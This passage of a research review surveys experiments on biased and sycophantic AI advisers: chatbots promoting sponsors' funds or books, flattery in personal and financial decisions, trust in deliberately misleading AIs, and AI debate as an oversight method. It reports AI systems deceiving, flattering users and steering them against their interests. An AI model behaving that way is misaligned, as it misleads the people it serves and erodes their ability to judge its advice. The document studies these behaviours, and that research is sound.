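A fair comparison for a biased chatbot is the advice people already get. The human advisers in the Bayreuth study earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they were promoting, and they also did a lot of harm. The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than untrained advisers. It is less certain that it was more persuasive than professionals, because only 200 investors spoke to a professional, and the small gap between the chatbot and professionals when both promoted the worse provider could have been due to chance.

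GPT-5 mini, which wrote the chatbot's arguments, rated them as more persuasive than the human advisers' arguments. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar ratings, which makes it less likely that GPT-5 mini's ratings simply reflected a bias towards its own writing.

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained actors posing as customers to real financial advisers. Some actors said they wanted to buy whatever had recently gone up, some held a lot of stock in their own employer, and some already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio of index funds. The advisers failed to correct customers' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that benefited the advisers. They recommended expensive actively managed funds even to customers who already had the index-fund portfolio.

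*Middle Class Economics Forum* (Schoar, 2015), a statement about the research, reports that the actors made more than 250 visits in the Boston area. Advisers encouraged index funds in 7.5% of the sessions and strongly pushed actively managed funds in half of them. When advisers mentioned fees, they usually played them down. Advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest, gave better and less biased advice than those registered only as brokers. The duty may not explain the whole difference, because advisers who accept it may also differ in other ways.

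The audit recorded what advisers said but, like the tests that count how often models favour a sponsor, did not measure what real customers then did. It does show that a chatbot without a sales target could improve on some of the advice people get now. But if the chatbot had a sales target, it could give the same bad advice to far more people at almost no extra cost.

### What labels and disclosure achieve

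Governments have often responded to biased advice by requiring advisers to disclose their interests. Schoar reports that Germany made financial advisers explain at the start of a session how they were paid, with no noticeable effect. Schoar thinks this is partly because advisers can easily overwhelm customers with information.

The disclosures in the AI experiments also achieved little, though both had limits. The bank's customers in the Bayreuth study knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their choice. They didn't know which choice would earn it, so they couldn't tell which way to correct the advice. Labels showed some book buyers which titles were sponsored, and the share who chose one was 5.7 percentage points lower than among buyers who saw no labels. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a reduction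 of about 12 points. The two groups took part about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels for this purpose on 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. People learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% in every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

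A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to hide its aim. Seeing the instructions as well roughly halved the effect, to 6.3 points. It also lowered people's opinion of the campaign behind the chatbot and increased their support for penalties against it, so few campaigns would volunteer such a notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the honesty of a notice depends on the organisation that writes it, and they want notices to be binding and open to audit.

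This result comes from politics and may not carry over to shopping. A "Sponsored" label identifies the product but doesn't warn buyers that the chatbot will talk down the alternatives. None of the shopping and investment experiments showed people the chatbot's selling instructions, which would be the obvious next test. More explicit warnings can also fail. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that justified people's behaviour in personal disputes, including one that warned of sycophancy and its harms. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but didn't reduce its influence.

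Regulators can instead restrict payments or the advice itself. Britain banned fund companies from making performance payments to advisers. Schoar worried that this could drive out independent firms or lead to other side payments, and preferred a stronger fiduciary duty. Greubel and colleagues note that EU law already requires firms that give investment advice to act in the client's best interests, but a chatbot that recommends a provider without naming a particular fund may fall outside that law.

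They propose that if two products offer the same benefits but one never pays more and sometimes pays less, a firm should not recommend the worse one unless it records a client-specific reason. An auditor could apply this rule to the two index funds with simple arithmetic, but not to the books, because nobody can say which of five novels a reader should have bought.

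## Experiments on flattery and whether users reward it

Investors gave fairly good ratings even to a chatbot that steered them to the worse fund provider, and they might rate a flattering chatbot higher still. Competition for users will push chatbot providers towards flattery only if users reward it. Two large experiments from 2026 produced conflicting results on whether users reward flattery and whether it distorts their decisions.

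### Advice on personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They used three sets of messages:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did. The human rate was 39%.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The researchers had picked posts where the forum's verdict went against the poster, so the human rate was zero.
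- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The paper's main figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, covers the first two sets. It is apparently a difference in percentage points, since a relative increase from zero is undefined. The rates count only replies that clearly took a side, which for the typical model were about 29% of the replies to general requests.

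Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person in the wrong in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an approving or disapproving AI. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the approving replies, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

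| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
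| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had used the disapproving AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the approving one. A warmer tone did not change the effect on participants' judgement. Telling them that a human had written the reply did not change it either, although they trusted the supposed human more.

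Forum users had already judged the person in the imagined disputes to be in the wrong, so participants who became surer they were right were probably mistaken. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it. But the experiments didn't include a group that received no advice or one that used a neutral AI, so it is unclear whether flattery raised the ratings or criticism lowered them. The researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to create.

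### Thirty decisions and a no-advice control

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30. The tasks included investing in a fund for a year, estimating a tax bill and sharing $3 with a stranger. Each one worked as follows:

1. The participant read the task and said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger little or a substantial amount.
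2. A computer assigned them at random to no chat, a chat with a standard chatbot modelled on ChatGPT, or a chat with a version told to help them feel confident in their leaning.
3. Those with a chatbot talked to it for two and a half to four minutes. Everyone then made a final choice.

The standard chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, its advice brought the choices of people leaning towards a high number and people leaning towards a low one closer together. If people had taken the arguments at face value, the two groups would have moved further apart. Without advice, their choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary), and the standard chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

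| | Standard chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between the groups | −0.22 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Change in average error, tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Change in certainty, tasks without a right answer | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The last three rows are in standard deviations, compared with no advice. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the only hint of a wider gap came when people said what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Most tasks had no correct answer, so a narrower gap wasn't necessarily an improvement. In the seven that did, the standard chatbot made people more accurate. The more sycophantic version's gain in accuracy was less reliable and shrank to 0.04 when the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks.

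Compared with the standard chatbot, the more sycophantic one also made people more confident in their subjective choices but changed those choices less. A provider that judged its chatbot by how confident customers felt afterwards would pick the more sycophantic version.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two groups apart. Only 10% expected the groups to converge as much as they did. The survey's questions about sycophancy came before those about choices, which may have encouraged pessimistic answers.

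### Why the findings about judgement differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice. Without their control group, Conlon and Schwardmann would have seen only that people ended 0.18 standard deviations further apart after using the more sycophantic chatbot than after using the standard one, and they might have concluded that flattery drives people apart.

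In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Among 1,099 people, those who had one conversation about a conflict with the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This suggests that much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may have come from the disapproving AI talking people into an apology. However, the two teams asked different questions, and a person can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more.

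The subject probably matters too. Someone deciding how much to invest has little pride at stake, and a chatbot can mention a fact they had overlooked. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account and can't supply the other person's. Conlon and Schwardmann also found convergence in tasks with a moral element, though these mostly involved small sums and strangers, and both researchers accept that flattery may do more harm in politics and personal conflicts.

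Their participants made actual choices, most of which could affect somebody's pay, whereas Cheng and colleagues mainly asked what people intended to do. Stated intentions are easier to shift, but a controlled experiment on whether people actually apologise to a sister, for example, would require a lot of follow-up.

Evidence from politics also suggests that the choice of comparison matters. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models in these experiments had no effect on attitudes.

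The political experiments also tested two parts of flattery separately. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A provider might therefore be able to drop the one-sided facts and keep a warm manner without losing much of what users like.

Sycophantic chatbots also led participants to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect when they compared sycophantic with neutral AI over three weeks, so this overconfidence may be short-lived or may depend on the topic.

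One experiment found harm from an unmodified chatbot. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. A standard GPT model hindered discovery and inflated people's confidence about as much as a version told to confirm their guesses. People learned more from random sequences that obeyed the true rule, because some of these contradicted what they expected. Users can't find out that their guess is wrong if an adviser shows them only examples that fit it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, by contrast, 38% of the standard chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning.

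### Users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann use a simple model to show how a biased adviser can still bring people's views closer together. Suppose Ann and Ben are deciding how much of $100 to put into shares. Ann leans towards $70 and Ben towards $30. The AI's evidence points to $50, but it shifts its answer $10 towards each user's view, telling Ann $60 and Ben $40. Both know to expect $10 of flattery, so they work out that the evidence points to $50. If they give that evidence and their own view equal weight, Ann invests $60 and Ben $40. This halves the gap between them, as an honest AI would have done.

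In general, the advice changes the gap by

w × [2(f − e) − g],

where g is the original gap, f is the amount of flattery, e is the amount users expect and w is the weight they give the AI's evidence. In the example, this is 0.5 × (0 − 40), or −$20. If the AI shaded its answers by $25 when users expected $10, the gap would narrow by only $5. If it shaded them by $10 and users expected none, the gap would narrow by $10. It widens only when flattery exceeds expectations by more than half the original gap. Unpredictable flattery does some damage as well, because users who can't tell how much to subtract give the evidence less weight.

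The model fits the finding that more flattery than usual weakened convergence. It also fits the finding that the standard chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among the rest. Regular users may have learned how much to discount, though they may just trust AI's information more.

It is less clear whether people discount flattery. They can recognise it, since participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated highly sycophantic bots 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than restrained ones. But people in the political experiments considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that Cheng and colleagues' participants called the approving and disapproving AIs objective at the same rate. Users may notice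 an agreeable manner without realising that the evidence is slanted, in which case they have no reason to correct for the slant.

Repeated flattery could also mislead users who discount it. Conlon and Schwardmann's model covers a single message. UNU's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another model, in which a perfectly rational user proposes a hunch, the AI endorses it, and the user returns with a bolder version for the AI to endorse. Even this user can become increasingly certain of something false, though four minutes on a tax question leaves little time for that to happen.

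### How much agreement users want

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked users whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. Users had some reason to answer honestly, because their answer had a small chance of deciding which chatbot they got. About 65% wanted the same one. That share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, which could be chance, and users rated that version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. The underlying model made a larger difference than sycophancy did, as users chose to keep GPT-5.2 about 5 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4o.

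This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants wanted to return to the approving AI. But in their live chats, the approving AI was about as sycophantic as leading commercial systems, and the comparison AI was much harsher. Conlon and Schwardmann started at a typical commercial level and increased sycophancy from there. Both results make sense if people like agreement up to roughly the amount chatbots already provide and gain nothing from more.

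Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared unmodified GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. In an automated test where a user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified version 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

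Two hundred people then each discussed subjects such as a four-day working week with one of the four chatbot versions. On five-point scales, satisfaction averaged 3.76 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the unmodified one, while trust averaged 3.73 and 4.26, respectively. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the unmodified one, but with about 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could have missed a small preference for extra flattery. Their instructions also changed the chatbot's manner, not just its willingness to agree, so a more tactful accuracy-first version might lose less approval.

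In a second task, 198 people used the same four versions to improve emails they had written. Those with the accuracy-first version added more words, but the finished emails were about equally good in every group. A provider is unlikely to attract users with franker feedback if they can't see any benefit from it.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants each discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of participants, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The other 45% preferred one of the less flattering AIs, so a provider that wants to be known for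 candour could still attract users.

Competition may therefore do little to make chatbots more flattering, but may hurt a provider that makes its own much less so. The models companies have released are consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the average imbalance had not risen since 2024. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the standard chatbot in the experiment. The tasks were mostly economic, so flattery about relationships could have changed differently over time.

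Providers may flatter users because users like flattery, but they may also do it to avoid scrutiny, as in Cheng and Reshidi's checking model.

### Whether flattered users come back

People who like a chatbot at the end of a conversation may not return to it the next month. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a control group had none. Users of the sycophantic AI felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster than it did among users of the neutral AI. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people.

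This looks like growing attachment, although dropout rates were similar for all three AIs. A $10 bonus for completing every session would have kept many participants using an AI they didn't much like.

People may behave quite differently once the payments stop. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day. In a follow-up survey, only 14 of 65 chatbot users (22%) said they had continued after the study ended, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players (62%). The study didn't vary flattery, but its results suggest that participation in a paid experiment isn't a reliable sign of lasting demand.

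The most direct evidence on flattery and retention comes from OpenAI. While preparing the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for sycophancy, the company tested several candidates on some of its users. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a blog post, quotes a New York Times report in which four employees said that users preferred one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The candidates differed in many ways, including their skill at science and coding, so flattery may not explain the whole difference.

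OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but commercial pressure continued. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the company's head of product declared a "Code Orange" over competition that October and aimed to increase daily users by 5% by year's end. GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users emotionally, and people missed GPT-4o's friendliness, so OpenAI brought back a warmer tone. This shows what the company believed would keep users, but a chatbot can be friendly without agreeing with false claims.

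Chat records offer weaker evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which users had developed delusional beliefs. Conversations lasted more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also tended to run longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience or told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. But users who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages, and these cases were unusual.

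Users may judge flattery more harshly once they have acted on it. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the AI might undermine a person's own judgement, for instance by drafting a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged. Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject, had the potential for severe harm of this kind. Users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations favourably at the time but poorly when they appeared to have acted on them. A provider that collects ratings at the end of each chat will mostly miss the poor ones.

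## Experiments on whether people can tell which adviser to believe

Competition favours accurate advisers only if users can recognise them. The theorems on competing advisers assume that users know how each adviser behaves, but real users have to work this out from the answers they get and whatever they later learn about the truth. In experiments, people do this fairly well when someone tells them the right answer after each piece of advice, and badly when nobody does.

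### Learning from an adviser's record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, wrote 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth scaled down to match it. Each question had two possible answers, and people got about half of them right. The first three experiments, with 671 students at an American university, worked as follows:

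1. Participants answered all the questions and rated their confidence in each answer.
2. They discussed four of the questions with an AI, for up to five minutes each. The AI had instructions to argue for a set answer and permission to make things up. Depending on the group, that answer was right every time, half the time or never.
3. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Others got no feedback.
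4. In a fifth conversation, the AI argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how often people switched.

The first two experiments ended with a question the participant felt unsure about. The third ended with the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI, which gave a different answer, was always wrong. The table shows the share of participants who switched to the AI's answer.

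| | AI had always been right | AI had been right half the time | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied less on an AI that had repeatedly been wrong. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce the AI's influence. The 10-point gap in the last row could be due to chance, since each group had only about 50 people.

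Of the people who had learned to trust the AI, 67% gave up a correct answer, even though participants had been about 95% sure of it on average. Those who gave it up relied on the AI's record more than on their own knowledge. A provider that wanted to slant only a few answers could exploit this trust.

People resisted some of the errors on their own. In the third experiment, among people who got no feedback and disagreed with the AI in one of the first four conversations, the AI persuaded 81% when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. But the group that had heard only wrong answers was no less likely to follow the AI at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

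Feedback didn't show people why an adviser was wrong, either. In the first experiment, participants whose AI was always wrong thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. Similarly, a shopper who notices a chatbot overpraising a sponsor's product may assume this was a mistake.

### Trust that starts high

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults took advice from GPT-5 or from another participant, and everyone got feedback. People ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of those with a human. The AI was already more persuasive on the first question, before the advisers had a track record. On that question, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%.

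A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. By the last question, an AI that had been right every time persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. These advisers were ordinary participants who often had to defend an answer they didn't understand, so a doctor or an accountant might have done better against the AI.

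High initial trust may be sensible, because the models could answer such questions correctly when nobody told them to mislead. But the experiments probably exaggerate how long misplaced trust would last, because participants earned nothing for correct answers and had all five conversations in one sitting. People with money at stake or months of experience might be more careful.

True answers had some advantage, but mainly when the listener already felt sure, and people usually ask for advice when they are unsure. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the AI was about 17 percentage points more successful with the right answer than with the wrong one when the listener was 90% confident, but only about 1 point more successful at 50% confidence. Confidence was also a poor guide to the truth, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were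 wrong.

Telling people how accurate an adviser is can partly replace feedback. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) had people read transcripts of an old American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants picked the contestant they believed, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, depending on the group, compared with 33% for random guessing.

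When people didn't know how accurate the AI was, those using the worst version were less accurate than they had been alone. When they did know, they relied on it less and no longer did worse than alone. Disclosure made little difference with the best version, because its accuracy matched what people expected of AI. The researchers could state the AI's exact accuracy because they had chosen which guesses to show. A commercial provider's published score usually comes from questions other than the user's own.

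### Two advisers in competition

A second adviser might expose the first one's errors even without outside feedback. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, tested this in a laboratory. A computer drew a number between −100 and 100, and a decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One adviser gained whenever she guessed positive, and the other whenever she guessed negative. Both knew the number and could lie about it, but bigger lies cost them more. In some groups both advisers sent her a report, and in others only one did.

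Decision-makers with two advisers guessed no better than those with one, even though the advisers were well informed and had directly opposed interests, which is close to the ideal case in theory. Each adviser spent about as much on lying as a lone adviser did, so the total roughly doubled. Decision-makers sometimes believed false reports and sometimes doubted true ones, although the rules allowed an equilibrium in which they would always have guessed correctly.

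Albertazzi and colleagues also review similar experiments, in which a second adviser sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. In one by Sheth, advisers could stay silent but not lie, and competition made them reveal more. In one by Agranov and colleagues, competing sellers lied more often and buyers became more gullible. Competition may therefore work better when advisers can only hide evidence than when they can invent it, as language models can.

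An adviser who is sometimes dishonest can gain more influence than an honest one, even when people learn the outcome every time. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) had people choose between two advisers in each of 20 rounds of a black-or-white lottery. Participants bet on the colour their chosen adviser recommended, but also saw the other adviser's recommendation and the result. Both advisers had the same evidence, and one always reported it honestly. The other was honest when chosen, but recommended the less likely colour when it was ignored and the evidence was weak.

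The reasoning behind this strategy is that clients reward an adviser for being confident and right. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights a client gives the two advisers, and c₁ and c₂ the probabilities they gave to the colour that won. After each round, the first adviser's new weight is

w₁c₁² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²),

and the client follows whichever adviser has the larger weight. Suppose the favourite has a weight of 0.7, its rival has 0.3, and the evidence gives black a 55% chance. If both advisers say so, the weights don't change and the client keeps ignoring the rival. If the rival instead gives white a 90% chance and white wins, the rival's weight rises to 0.63 and the client switches. White wins 45% of the time. If black wins, the rival loses nearly all its weight, but the client wasn't following it anyway.

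Across seven studies with 802 people, participants increasingly favoured the strategic adviser over the honest one as the rounds went by, even though its recommendations were never more likely to be right. In one study, this trend could have been due to chance. Groups that voted and pairs who discussed the choice also came to favour the strategic adviser, and the effect was strongest when the evidence was weakest. People were most likely to switch advisers after losing a bet when the adviser they had ignored had recommended the other colour.

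An adviser that is wrong every time stands out within four questions, but luck can hide a moderately bad one for much longer. If one adviser always follows evidence that is right 55% of the time and another always contradicts that evidence, the second still has a 41% chance of being right at least half the time over 20 rounds. The expected gap in their accuracy takes about 400 rounds to reach twice its standard error.

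Some people barely consider an adviser's quality. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) asked 307 people to guess the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. A computerised adviser was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time). The first piece of advice was free. Before learning whether it was right, participants could buy advice on a second draw for 1% of the prize for a correct guess.

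With seven green balls, a perfect adviser says "green" 70% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. An adviser that says "green" is therefore 58% likely to be perfect, and one that says "blue" is 38% likely to be. Participants ignored this clue. They bought more advice equally often after either answer, and about half didn't change their opinion of the adviser at all, though they did use the advice when they guessed.

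Depending on the version, between about a fifth and a third of participants always bought advice or never did. The rest tended to follow a "win-stay, lose-shift" rule. They usually repeated their last decision to buy or not to buy after a correct guess, and were about as likely to change it as to repeat it after a wrong one. The rule couldn't help them, because they had a new adviser every round.

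In Bregolin and colleagues' experiment, advisers that confirmed people's expectations won no extra business. This counts against an assumption in some theories of reputation, including Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of news outlets and Cheng and Reshidi's model of sycophancy, that users judge an adviser partly by how its answers compare with what they expected. But the experiment involved coloured balls, so participants had no pride at stake, and people might react differently to a chatbot that agrees with them about a quarrel.

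In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, people blended their advisers' answers instead of choosing between them. The 69 players forecast figures for a city, such as the number of applications for a grant, and could revise their forecasts after seeing advice. The researchers wrote the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from the city's own AI system or a personal AI assistant. When players could see advice from both, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first estimate, 0.37 to the city's system and 0.28 to the assistant in their final forecasts.

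In some rounds, the city's system and the assistant erred by the same amount in opposite directions, so averaging the two would have given the correct answer. Players' average error was 24.9 in those rounds and 30.3 in comparable rounds where the errors were not matched in this way, a difference that could be due to chance. Some error remained because players also gave some weight to their own first estimates.

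Users must get a second opinion before they can compare advisers, and small obstacles put them off. When players had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see the assistant's advice, they saw it in 51% of rounds. With ten-character codes they saw it in 25%, partly because many tried and ran out of time. Across all the rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 players never saw the assistant's advice. Asking two chatbots the same question and comparing their answers probably takes more effort than typing a code, so many users may hear from only one adviser.

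### Two AIs argue before a judge

AI safety researchers have studied debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. They hope debate will let people supervise systems cleverer than themselves, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is right half the time, and the judge can question the AI.

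Khan and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known early results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. AIs debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker AI models reached 76% as judges, compared with 48% without help.

Those debates gave judges evidence from the stories as well as arguments. A single adviser can withhold this evidence, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many human judges made mistakes in earlier consultancy experiments because the adviser obscured the relevant passages. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had a smaller advantage in mathematics, coding and logic. Real chatbots usually choose their own answers, and the paper adds that forcing an AI to defend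 an answer it wouldn't choose can make a single adviser look worse than it is.

Debate has since helped people judge disputed claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AIs. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that such aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim in three short turns each. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6%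 after it. With a single adviser, accuracy was 51.3% before the advice and 48.8% after.

Part of that rise may have occurred only because the judges happened to start low. Guessing between two options should be right half the time, so a group that began at 41.3% would be expected to gain almost 9 points by guessing. The two groups' final scores are a fairer comparison. They also differed by about 9 points, but chance could explain that gap if the groups were as small as they appear to have been. Judges who heard a debate on one claim and then answered a related question improved from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues present this as evidence that the benefit carries over, but the improvement was far from statistically significant. The best human result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%, came from a weighted vote among several judges.

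Debates improved AI judges' accuracy less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed their verdicts, minorities with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than minorities with the wrong answer. The opposite happened in panels of different kinds of judges.

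These debates also favour the truth more than the chatbot market does. One side always defends the right answer, the debaters are equally skilled, and the judge hears both on the same question. Commercial chatbots may all give the same wrong answer, and a user normally hears from only one at a time. A user could get closer to a debate by asking a second chatbot to argue against the first one's answer.

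### Assistants for forecasters

People who use AI to forecast usually have to decide how far to trust it before anyone knows the outcome. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six questions about future events and let them consult an AI assistant. One version had instructions to follow the methods of superforecasters, such as breaking a problem into smaller parts. Another had instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. The control group had a weaker model that offered no predictions.

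Both assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. One question strongly affected this result. Without it, the gain was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the poor one.

Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that even a noisy assistant can be useful. But their trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether either assistant made people more accurate than working alone. The poor assistant also ran on an advanced model and may have supplied useful facts along with its bad predictions. Participants couldn't check its forecasts against outcomes because the events hadn't happened yet.

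An accurate AI can also leave people with a poor sense of how much they know. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They judged 100 images with feedback after each one, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then judged new images alone. Some saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Others saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and often close to 0% or 100%, and others saw only the AI's verdicts.

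In the first stage, people were right slightly less than 70% of the time, yet nearly half of the probabilities they gave were at most 10% or at least 90%. Their probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about 25 percentage points. By the final stage, this gap had narrowed to about 20 points among people who had seen the cautious probabilities, but had hardly changed in the other two groups. All three groups got slightly better at recognising cancerous cells, so the cautious AI seems mainly to have taught people to sound less certain.

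The corrected probabilities described the AI more accurately but did not improve users' own calibration. A provider that measured only its model's calibration would choose them. Judging cells differs from forecasting elections or inflation, so a cautious forecasting assistant might not have the same effect. The paper also cites earlier research in which feedback on outcomes did not improve people's calibration. People can therefore learn from feedback to avoid a bad adviser without learning how sure to be of their own judgement.

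### Which subjects give users enough feedback

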